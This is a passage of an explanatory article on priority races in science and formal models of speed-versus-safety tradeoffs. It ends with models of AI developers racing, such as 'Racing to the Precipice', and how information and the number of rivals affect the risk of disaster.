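# Priority Races, Publication Pressure and Risk-Taking in Science, and the Comparison with AI Release Races

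## Why scientists compete to be first

Credit for a scientific discovery goes by convention to whoever makes it public first. Sociologists and philosophers call this the priority rule. When two or more teams compete to publish the same result first, they are in a priority race, and scientists say the losing team has been "scooped".

The rule gives scientists a reason to hurry. A hurried team may publish before checking its work properly or take chances with people's safety. Researchers have good evidence that racing lowers the quality of research, but they have studied its effect on safety much less directly.

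### Recognition as property

The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the standard explanation of the rule in a 1957 paper on priority disputes. Scientists working independently often reach the same result, and *Merton's sociology of science*, an overview of his work, quotes his remark that the history of science records thousands of such cases. According to the summary of Merton in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021), people who are otherwise dignified and reserved will then fight "tooth and nail" for sole credit. Merton thought vanity a weak explanation, because modest people fought too, and so did friends and bystanders who stood to gain nothing.

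Merton argued that scientists quarrel over priority more because they take the norms of science seriously than because of bad character. He described the purpose of science as the "extension of certified knowledge" (quoted in *The reward system of science*). Repeating what is already known doesn't extend it, so scientists prize originality above other virtues. They also hold that findings belong to everybody, a norm Merton called "communism". A mathematician who publishes a theorem cannot charge others for using it or forbid them to build on it. Recognition for the discovery is the only property the discoverer keeps, which is why, on Merton's account, scientists see a false claim to priority as a kind of theft.

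The dispute over calculus shows how bitter a fight over priority can get. Isaac Newton worked out his methods in the 1660s and left them largely in manuscript. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his own version in the 1670s and published it in 1684, twenty years before Newton printed a full account. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, ruled in Newton's favor in a report he had helped to draft. Historians now credit both men with discovering calculus independently. In effect, Newton's side gave priority to whoever had the idea first, and Leibniz's side to whoever published first. Modern science mostly goes by publication, so a scientist who leaves a result unpublished can lose the credit to a rival who finds it independently.

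### Darwin on "species-mongers"

Complaints that the rule rewards poor work are also old. Zoologists print the name of a species' first describer after its Latin name, permanently. In 1849 Charles Darwin was in the middle of a long study of barnacles and was finding half a dozen names for every genus and not one careful description of any species. In a letter to Hugh Edwin Strickland on 29 January, he called the naming practice "the greatest curse to natural History". He expected the bad work to continue as long as "species-mongers" could see their own names attached to a species after describing it in two or three lines. He enclosed a short paper, now lost, proposing that zoologists keep the oldest name for a species but drop the describer's, and refer readers to a good description in a standard work, which would give some of the credit to people who had taken care.

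Strickland was a naturalist who had served with Darwin on the committee that drew up the British Association's rules for naming animals. In his reply of 31 January 1849, he conceded that the practice might be "a premium on hasty & careless work", and admitted that this had never occurred to him. But he would not give up priority. He argued that the date of a publication is a fact while the merit of a description is an opinion, and that if names went by merit, a zoologist working twenty years later could always write a better description and claim the name. He also thought the rule fair to obscure people, such as a poor village doctor in Pomerania who could publish only in a local magazine with a print run of perhaps a hundred. To shame careless authors publicly, he proposed that a committee rank works describing new species by merit and expose the worst authors in the lowest class.

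Darwin eventually gave in and followed the rule, using the oldest names in his barnacle books. His complaint is one expert's account of one field. He had no comparison group of naturalists working without the incentive, and another possible cause of the mess, mentioned in Strickland's letter, was the many "half educated" newcomers then entering zoology. Still, Darwin had described the mechanism that later researchers would model and test, in which scientists gain little credit from taking more care because credit depends mostly on being first.

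### From credit to a career

Credit takes many forms. Merton's examples, which Rubin and Schneider list, include a law or effect named after the scientist, the Nobel Prize, election to an academy and a place in the history books. The philosopher Michael Strevens adds everyday examples such as a sizeable office and the attention of graduate students. Stephan and Levin (1996) distinguish the wish for priority from two other motives, love of the puzzle and money. In a modern career, the wish for priority is hard to separate from the need for money.

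A principal investigator heads a research group and is responsible for its grants, staff and experiments. Grant panels cannot know how good the group's next project will be, so they look at its past papers, and often at how prominent the journals were. Hiring committees do much the same. A group that comes second may have to settle for a lesser journal, and the loss can fall hardest on a doctoral student or a junior researcher on a short contract, who may have only one or two papers to show. Winning also makes later wins more likely, because a grant pays for the people and equipment that produce the next result, and well-known scientists tend to get more attention for comparable work, a pattern Merton named the Matthew effect.

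Scientists have more to lose from being beaten to a result when funding is scarce. A strong group can lose a race and still get its grant if the funder supports half of all applicants, but a single missing paper may cause a rejection if the funder supports only one in ten. Scientific American's *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand* (2012) made this argument when success rates at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, had just reached an all-time low. The essay blamed tighter funding for a steep rise in unhealthy competition and for growing numbers of papers retracted because of fraud or error. Its evidence is suggestive at best, because it relies on trends that occurred at the same time, and retractions also increase when editors and readers look harder for mistakes.

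The desire to be first predates competition for scarce funding. Newton, for example, fought for priority without depending on grants. James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* (1968) described the discovery of DNA's structure as an open race, and some readers took it as a portrait of a new, competitive kind of scientist. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, treated the belief that this competitiveness was new as a myth. Scarce money and posts add a penalty for losing that goes beyond hurt pride.

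### The case for the priority rule

Economists and philosophers have defended the priority rule on several grounds. One is that outsiders can't easily check how hard or how well a scientist is thinking, so a university that paid for effort would have to take the scientist's word for it. Published results are visible to everyone, so the rule rewards those instead. It mainly rewards the first discovery because a second discovery of the same fact adds much less.

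Rewarding priority also encourages disclosure, because scientists get credit for a finding only by making it public. Economists call knowledge a public good because, once it is out, anyone can use it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. This makes knowledge hard to sell, so an inventor who wants to profit from an idea has reason to keep it secret or patent it. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) contrasted this commercial world of "technology" with "science", where people treat knowledge as a common stock, and examined how well priority fits with the norm of disclosure. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1997), in *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, said more directly that the rule of priority is the incentive to disclose in science.

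The threat of losing priority pushed Darwin to publish his theory of natural selection. He had worked on it for about twenty years without publishing it when, in June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same idea. Friends arranged for papers by both men to be read together within weeks, and *On the Origin of Species* came out the following year. But the incentive encourages openness only at publication. Until then, scientists have reason to hide promising leads from rivals, and *Scientific American* listed secrecy among the priority rule's drawbacks.

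The most surprising defence concerns how scientists divide themselves among different approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or they can guess and build models. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all choose crystallography, and if it fails, nobody finds the structure.

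In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the one before, so past some point the community gains more by putting people on the weaker method. Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's probability of success divided by the number of people using it. As crystallography gets crowded, that chance shrinks until someone would do better by switching to model-building. Switching stops when nobody can gain from it, which happens when the numbers on the two methods are roughly in proportion to their values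 of p.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1. Kitcher's formulas, which assume that at most one method can work, then give the following results.

| How the chemists divide | On crystallography | On model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |
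| Prize-seekers left to themselves | 63 | 37 | 79.2% |
| Best possible division | 53 | 47 | 79.5% |

The selfish chemists do almost as well as a perfect planner could, and far better than the high-minded ones. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, built on this result to explain why science has the rule at all. He took the rule in a strict form, in which only achievement counts and only the first discovery is an achievement, and argued that it is especially good at distributing researchers for society's benefit in certain kinds of situation. (Real runners-up usually keep part of the credit, and data on protein structures show roughly how much.)

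The result has limits, some of which Kitcher pointed out. If a method needs a minimum number of workers to have a real chance, a scientist who switches to it alone gains nothing, and a large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on one approach. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. Rubin and Schneider question a more basic assumption, that the community credits the right person. Credit builds up as individual scientists hear about a discovery and attach a name to it, and they may hear the wrong name. For example, social scientists know a famous model of residential segregation as Thomas Schelling's, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal, drawing on dissertation work from twenty years earlier. In Rubin and Schneider's model, well-connected scientists gain prestige at the expense of marginalised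 groups even when nobody is biased and skill is equal, and the priority rule can push researchers away from the best division of labour.

Another of Kitcher's simplifications matters more for haste. He assumed that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct as soon as it arrives. A sloppy answer would then win nothing, so a chemist would have no reason to cut corners. Real results can take years to check, and by then the author may already have the grant or the job. Kitcher's argument about spreading researchers out may well be right, but it doesn't show that they will work carefully once they are racing.

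### What a hurried scientist may give up

Haste is best known for making results less reliable. A biologist who hears that a rival is close may skip a control experiment or a repeat, which makes the published finding more likely to be wrong. Haste can also endanger people in the laboratory, as when a chemist scales up a reaction without testing it behind a shield. It can endanger outsiders too, for instance if a microbiologist handles a dangerous organism with weaker containment than it needs. This last is an external harm, meaning that it falls on people who did not choose to take the risk.

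Unreliable work and risk acceptance can occur separately. Risk acceptance means knowingly or carelessly going ahead with a hazard that more time, money or review would have reduced. A team can reach a sound result by dangerous methods, or publish a worthless paper without putting anyone at risk. The credit system offers some protection against unreliable work, because rivals have a motive to find errors in a published result and its author has a reputation to lose. It offers very little against risk acceptance, because readers of a paper usually cannot tell whether someone worked without a shield or a containment cabinet, and a risk that caused no accident leaves no trace in the data.

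Most research on scientific competition measures how reliable the results are, largely because papers and data are public and researchers can compare thousands of them. Laboratory accidents are rarer, and records of them are incomplete. Evidence that scientists who race to publish produce worse results makes it plausible that they also take more safety risks, but a scientist who skips a tedious check may still handle a virus carefully.

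Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete in release races, each trying to bring out a more capable model or product before its rivals. Like scientists, they must decide how much testing to do first. They want customers and investment as well as credit, and a badly tested model could harm people far outside the company.

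## Models of the choice between speed and quality

A scientist with a promising result has to decide how long to keep improving it before publishing. Extra time usually makes the work better, but a rival may publish first. Economists and evolutionary modellers have described this choice mathematically. Their models show when rushing benefits a scientist and how much that depends on the way runners-up are treated, but they can't prove that real scientists rush.

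Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher’s Dilemma*, analysed a general model of priority races in which researchers have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it. Only the first to disclose gets any credit. The race lowers the quality of research, although more efficient researchers always let their ideas mature longer than less efficient opponents. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built on this work by allowing the runner-up to keep part of the credit and having scientists choose how hard to try to enter the race. The second change leads to the prediction that scientists do their worst work on the most promising projects.

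### The Hill and Stein model

Hill and Stein model two scientists working independently on the same project. They had structural biology in mind, where teams determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Each scientist first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. The investment, I, might be time spent writing a grant proposal or growing a crystal of the protein by trial and error. The probability of getting started, g(I), rises with the investment, but each further increase helps less. A scientist who fails to start gets nothing and loses the investment.

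A scientist who starts a project then chooses the maturation period, m, the time spent improving the project before making it public. Quality, Q(m), rises with m, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a maximum of 1. For example, a crystallographer can use the time to grow better crystals by repeatedly adjusting the temperature or acidity. Projects also differ in potential, P, the value of a perfect answer, which is high for a protein that matters for drug development. The finished project is worth P × Q(m), so Q(m) is the share of the potential that the scientist achieves.

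The first team to finish receives a share θ₁ of that value as credit, and the second receives a smaller share, θ₂. The extra credit for coming first is the priority premium. Neither team can see the other's progress. Each knows the probability that the other started, and believes that the other's starting date is equally likely to be any time from Δ years before its own to Δ years after.

The scientist chooses m to make the following quantity as large as possible:

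e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

The first term discounts later credit at a rate r per year. The bracket is the scientist's expected share of the credit, where π is the chance of finishing first. A longer maturation period raises Q(m) but delays the reward and lowers π. If a rival is certain to be in the race and Δ is one year, each extra month of work lowers the chance of winning by about four percentage points.

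At the best choice of m, the benefit of a little more time exactly balances its cost. In the appendix to the paper, Hill and Stein show that when both scientists reason this way they settle on the same m, which satisfies

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g(θ₁ − θ₂) / (Δ × [2θ₁ − g(θ₁ − θ₂)])

Here g is the probability that the rival got started. The left side is the rate at which the work is improving, as a proportion of its current quality, and it falls as m grows. The right side is the loss from waiting, which includes both the delay itself and the credit the scientist can expect to lose to the rival. When this loss is larger, the scientist stops sooner.

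With no rival, g is zero and the condition becomes Q′(m) / Q(m) = r. Hill and Stein show that a planner who cared only about knowledge, not about who produced it, would choose the same m. Competition for priority therefore causes the whole shortfall in quality in the model.

### Why promising projects suffer most

Hill and Stein prove three propositions:

1. When a rival is more likely to be in the race, scientists spend less time on the project and its quality falls.
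2. Scientists invest more in starting projects with higher potential, so these projects are more likely to end in a race.
3. Scientists therefore finish high-potential projects sooner and do them less well.

A project's potential, P, affects haste indirectly, because important projects attract more people and each of them then has more reason to hurry. It has no direct effect. P does not appear in the condition for m because a more important project raises the gain from careful work and the loss from being scooped in the same proportion. A scientist who was sure of having no rival would therefore take as much care over a great discovery as over a minor one.

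This chain depends on scientists agreeing in advance about which projects are promising. Hill and Stein expect it to matter most in fields where the unsolved problems are well defined, such as the study of protein structures, and less in fields where researchers don't know where to look for important results. If researchers disagree about what is worth doing, a project with high potential won't necessarily attract many competitors.

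### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented values to show the size of the effects. Let Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), with m in years, and let r be 0.1. Suppose a rival is certain to be in the race (g = 1), start times differ by at most one year either way (Δ = 1), and the two credit shares add up to 1. With this Q(m), the rate of improvement Q′(m) equals 1 − Q(m), so the condition above simplifies to

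Q = 1 / (1 + r + θ₁ − θ₂)

Two of the credit splits in the table come from Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). They estimated that the losing paper in a protein-structure race receives 44% of the pair's citations. Scientists expect the loser to get only 41% as many citations as the winner, which would give the winner about 71% of the total and the loser 29%.

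| Situation | Gap between shares, θ₁ − θ₂ | Months spent on the project | Quality | Value of the result after allowing for delay (no rival = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 29 | 0.91 | 100 |
| Credit splits 56 to 44 | 0.12 | 21 | 0.82 | 97 |
| Loser gets 41% of the winner's credit | 0.42 | 13 | 0.66 | 83 |
| Winner takes all | 1 | 8 | 0.48 | 62 |

The 0.82 in the second row is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.12). The last column accounts for a rushed result arriving sooner. Speed makes up for most of the lost quality when the runner-up keeps a good share of the credit, but for much less of it when the winner gets all the credit.

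Scientists decide how long to work according to the split they expect, so the third row may describe their behaviour better than the second. In this example, an exaggerated fear of losing lowers quality from 0.82 to 0.66, although the real rewards are the same. Better information about what happens to runners-up would then raise quality even if the rewards stayed the same.

The example also shows that a project's potential affects its quality by attracting rivals. Under the split that scientists expect, if a dull project has only a one in four chance of attracting a rival, its quality is 0.85, compared with 0.66 for an exciting project that is certain to attract one.

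Sharing credit equally would remove the reason to rush, but Hill and Stein warn in slides on the paper that cutting the priority premium does not always make society better off. A scientist who turns out to have no rival gets the first-place share, so moving credit from first place to second lowers the expected reward for starting a project. Scientists may then invest less in starting projects, and some problems may go unsolved for longer.

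### How hasty methods spread

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates a population of scientists whose research strategies differ most importantly in how many observations they collect for each study. A larger sample takes longer to gather, which gives competitors more time to publish first. The simulation runs for many generations, and scientists in each one tend to copy the successful strategies of the last. Unlike scientists in the Hill and Stein model, they do not need to weigh up the risks to choose a strategy.

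When the first to publish gets most of the reward, scientists who use small samples do well and others copy them. Over generations, typical sample sizes shrink, so studies become less reliable and the average study conveys less information. A young researcher could pick up these habits from a successful laboratory without intending to cut corners.

The harm from small samples comes from low statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Take a standard comparison of two groups, with a medium-sized effect and the usual 5% threshold for significance. With 64 people in each group, the study has a power of about 80%, and with 20 people in each group, only about 34%. If one in ten of the hypotheses that scientists test is true, about 64% of the positive findings will be correct with the larger groups, and about 43% with the smaller ones. (These figures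 are a textbook calculation and don't come from the simulation.)

Tiokhin and colleagues then tested changes to the rules. One was scoop protection, a journal's promise to consider a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same finding. They modelled it as a larger payoff for the second team, and it weakened the pressure towards small samples. Scoop protection corresponds to a higher θ₂ in the Hill and Stein model, where it also reduces haste.

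Longer preparation for each study also reduced the advantage of haste. Suppose a small study takes 10 days and a large one 100 days. A hasty scientist can finish ten small studies while a careful colleague finishes one large study. If every study also needs 50 days of preparation, the small study takes 60 days and the large one 150, so the hasty scientist finishes only two and a half studies for each large one. Pre-registration, in which researchers publicly commit to a plan before collecting data, adds preparation time of this kind. For the same reason, Tiokhin and colleagues warn that reforms meant to make science more efficient, such as faster decisions by journals, could encourage worse research.

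In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results, meaning studies that find no effect, made running many small studies an easy way to collect rewards. Small studies often miss real effects, and a publication earned the same reward whatever the statistical power of the study behind it. Many reformers want journals to publish more negative results, but *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a blog post by one of the modellers, concludes that rewarding them could backfire unless somebody also controls the quality of the studies.

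The same post quotes a reviewer who found the major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That is a fair description of the main finding, since small samples are bound to spread if large ones take more time, researchers who delay lose out to rivals, and nobody rewards statistical power. The simulation is more useful for comparing reforms, because the effects of start-up costs and negative results are harder to guess. It shows the direction of each effect, but a journal can't use it to estimate how many additional careful studies a particular policy would produce.

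Pressure to publish many papers can spread poor methods, as can competition for priority. In *The natural selection of bad science*, an earlier evolutionary model, success depends on the number of publications. More effort improves a laboratory's work but reduces its output, and the laboratories that publish most pass on their methods to the most successors. Low effort can therefore spread even if no two laboratories study the same question. If a field is full of hurried papers, the cause may be pressure to publish a lot, races to be first, or both.

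### A model in which competition improves research

Competition can also discourage misconduct. *Competition for publication-based rewards* (Felgenhauer, 2024) models a researcher who wants to publish an interesting claim that is as likely to be false as true. The researcher can run experiments in private and show the editor only a favourable one, a practice related to p-hacking, or can fake the data, which guarantees publication. A researcher who publishes gets a reward, such as an academic job.

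Felgenhauer then adds a second researcher, who works on a different claim but wants the same job. If both publish, each has an even chance of getting it. This lowers the average value of a publication, which hurts the faker more than the experimenter because the faker is more likely to publish. Suppose that faking always leads to publication, that experimenting does so 60% of the time, and that a publication is worth 1. If competition halves that value, the faker's expected reward falls by 0.5 and the experimenter's by 0.3. The drawbacks of faking are unchanged, so some researchers who would have faked data will now experiment instead, and none will switch from experimenting to faking.

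Competition also makes researchers give up sooner on a claim that keeps failing. In one of Felgenhauer's examples, faking results costs too much to be worthwhile. Each experiment gives the right answer three times in four and costs 11% of the value of the job, and a job won with a false claim is worth 80% as much as one won with a true claim. A researcher with no competitor would keep experimenting until they got a publishable result, so every claim would be published and the editor would be right half the time. With a competitor, there is an equilibrium in which each researcher stops after at most six attempts and the editor is right about 59% of the time.

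Neither researcher in Felgenhauer's model loses anything by being slow. Felgenhauer leaves races to publish first for future work, so the result does not contradict Hill and Stein's. Their model leaves out Felgenhauer's mechanism, because in it a fall in the overall value of a project has no direct effect on how long scientists work on it. A scientist who competes for both a discovery and a job may face both pressures, and theory alone can't establish which is stronger.

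Felgenhauer's result also depends on the reward staying equally attractive. If universities and other employers both cut hiring during a pandemic, an academic job becomes harder to get but also more valuable to people with no good alternative. The more serious forms of misconduct may then become more tempting again.

### What the results depend on

We have the most reason to expect haste when extra time is the main way to improve the work. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists can't hire more people to do the same checks in half the time. If they could, a race might increase spending without lowering quality. A similar objection applies to the publication-count model, which assumes that producing more papers means doing each one less well. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, argues instead that researchers can add papers to their CVs without necessarily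 lowering the quality of their work. One way is to collaborate, since several people can list the same paper.

Scientists can have an incentive to rush even when readers can judge the quality of their work. Kitcher's chemists had no reason to cut corners because everyone could recognise a wrong answer at once. In the Hill and Stein model, readers also see the quality of the work, and credit rises in proportion to it, but scientists still rush because a slightly worse result can earn more credit than a better one if it is published first. Better checking after publication would therefore not remove the incentive in this model, although it would probably help in Tiokhin and colleagues' model, where weak studies earn as much as strong ones.

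Quality depends heavily on how far apart the rivals' start times can be. In the worked example, when the winner takes all, quality rises from 0.48 to 0.77 if start times can differ by up to five years instead of one, because a few months of extra work are then much less likely to decide who wins.

Secrecy also affects the choice between speed and quality. Hill and Stein point out that if other teams stayed out once one team had started a project, that team could take its time. Structural biology once had a similar custom. In the 1970s, researchers published a notice when they had grown crystals of a protein, and other teams usually left them to solve the structure. The custom broke down when the field grew too large.

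Seeing a rival's progress doesn't remove the pressure if rivals keep competing. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other's breakthroughs while they pursue an innovation that requires two breakthroughs. When releasing a product is cheap, a firm may release a half-finished version to get in first, and may then lose interest in completing it. A fixed cost of release, such as a patent fee or a clinical trial, can lead firms to complete the innovation, much as start-up costs favour larger studies in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues. But high release costs also make innovation less profitable. When the complete innovation is valuable enough, Llambias and Murphy find that low release costs are better, because firms invest more and can build on what their rivals release early.

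All these models deal with the quality or completeness of the work, and none includes harm to other people. In the Hill and Stein model, scientists who do worse work lose some credit, which limits how much they rush, but skipping a safety precaution usually carries no such penalty.

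## Models of races in which speed costs safety

When other people bear part of the harm from rushing, even a team that knows the exact odds has reason to take too much risk.

Suppose a laboratory can finish a month earlier by skipping a precaution, and the month is worth $5,000 to it. Skipping the precaution adds a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 million of damage, $100,000 of it to the laboratory and $900,000 to its neighbours. The laboratory's expected loss is $1,000, so it comes out $4,000 ahead on average. The total expected loss is $10,000, twice what the month is worth. The laboratory has already judged the danger correctly, so better information about it would not change the decision.

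The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies this argument to AI companies. Many possible harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

New technology also benefits people other than its maker, which can offset the neglected harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a lone firm's choice of when to deploy matches society's interest if the harm to others is the same multiple of the firm's liability as the benefit to consumers is of its profit. In a simplified one-off version, suppose a product earns the firm 10 and gives users another 30 if it is safe, but costs the firm 20 and other people 60 if it is not. The firm and society would both accept up to a one in three chance that the product is unsafe. If the harm to others is 600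 instead, society should accept only about 6%, but the firm's limit stays at one in three. The external-harm argument is therefore strongest for disasters much larger than anything the firm could pay for.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of safety in a technology race adds rivals to this picture. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first true AI, though they note that the model also suits other races with a large advantage to finishing first. It has five rules:

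- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
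- A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, while capability can add up to 10.

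Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own. They first suppose that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it would then be more likely to cause a disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

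s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team also knows its rivals' capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the first formula gives s = 1 when neither has any information, so there is no risk. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 and each team knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, because a disaster is no worse for it than defeat. Its score would then be 1.2, which the stronger team can match only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and the chance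 of disaster rises to 70%. When the gap is wider, making capabilities public can lower the risk instead. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.6, the leader can choose total safety and still win if both are public.

The first row of the table uses the published formulas and averages over all possible pairs of capabilities. Each later row makes one change to the first.

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
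|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability matters less (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In all these cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions, so cutting corners only raises the chance of disaster. A team cuts corners because its rivals would overtake it if it alone were careful.

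### The prize and the neglected harm

The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not include outsiders, so the teams would behave the same way whether a disaster harmed only themselves or millions of other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to win the prize from the neglect of harm to others, but the only others it includes are rival companies.

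In Gan's model, N companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, so within limits each extra month of delay removes some hazard. A company keeps slowing down until the hazard removed by another month falls to a certain hurdle. For companies under a common rule, the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. For a company in a race, it is

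Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is Nr because a company counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from rivals.

Gan considers a scenario with three companies and r at 0.25% a month. The hurdle rises from 0.25% to 0.75% because each company ignores the others' losses, and then to 8.3% because they compete for the prize. The racing companies reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under the best common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Each of the two problems raises the chance far more when the other is present. Without the contest, the chance would be 12%. If each company counted all the hazard that its own research adds but still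 competed for the prize, it would be 33%.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The contest therefore plays a large role partly because Gan assumed a very fast race.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

Two other models support the result for enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race between two states and finds that when enmity has any effect, it increases the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that states take fewer precautions as enmity rises. However, the three models are closely related, and all define enmity as the harm a competitor suffers when a rival wins.

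Adding rivals usually increases the danger, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of five is less likely to be weak than the winner of two. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the chance of disaster from about 10% to 22%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

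In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources reduces the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and increases it when the number is above.

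In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If each new company adds its own source of hazard, companies may slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Choi and colleagues describe a case where competition makes firms too cautious. If rivals' products are likely to share the same faults, a firm can wait for another to launch and learn from the result, so sometimes too few firms launch. This happens only if firms can survive a mistake and withdraw the product.

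The models also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down too if the company credibly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and speed up if it is small.

### Why information can raise or lower the danger

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position might win without cutting corners, and if it won, it would bear the consequences of any carelessness. Once it learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, it has more to gain from cutting corners.

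That result relies on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

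Making capabilities public now reduces the pressure to cut precautions when rivals learn that they are far apart, but increases it when they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger in highly decisive races, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety gives little advantage even in a close race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private when decisiveness, m, is below about 6. In both models, complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

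In both models teams choose their precautions once, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop at any time but cannot restart, and here being able to watch each other can help. If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, there is a point beyond which neither continues, because each knows that if it stopped, the other would stop too. If firms detect a stop slowly enough, or have too little trust that the other is rational, both may race on until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, however, faster detection can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, which can rule out an early stop by both.

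*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the hazard is low, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies is a race at full speed. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can gain a larger lead before its rival notices.

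Companies could also share the technical findings themselves. If every company in Gan's model published at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that delays, private research and foreign rivals would weaken this effect. The danger from information therefore depends on what people learn. A team can become reckless when it learns that a rival is equally able, but it can safely slow down when it sees that the rival has done so.

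### Laggards and safer technology

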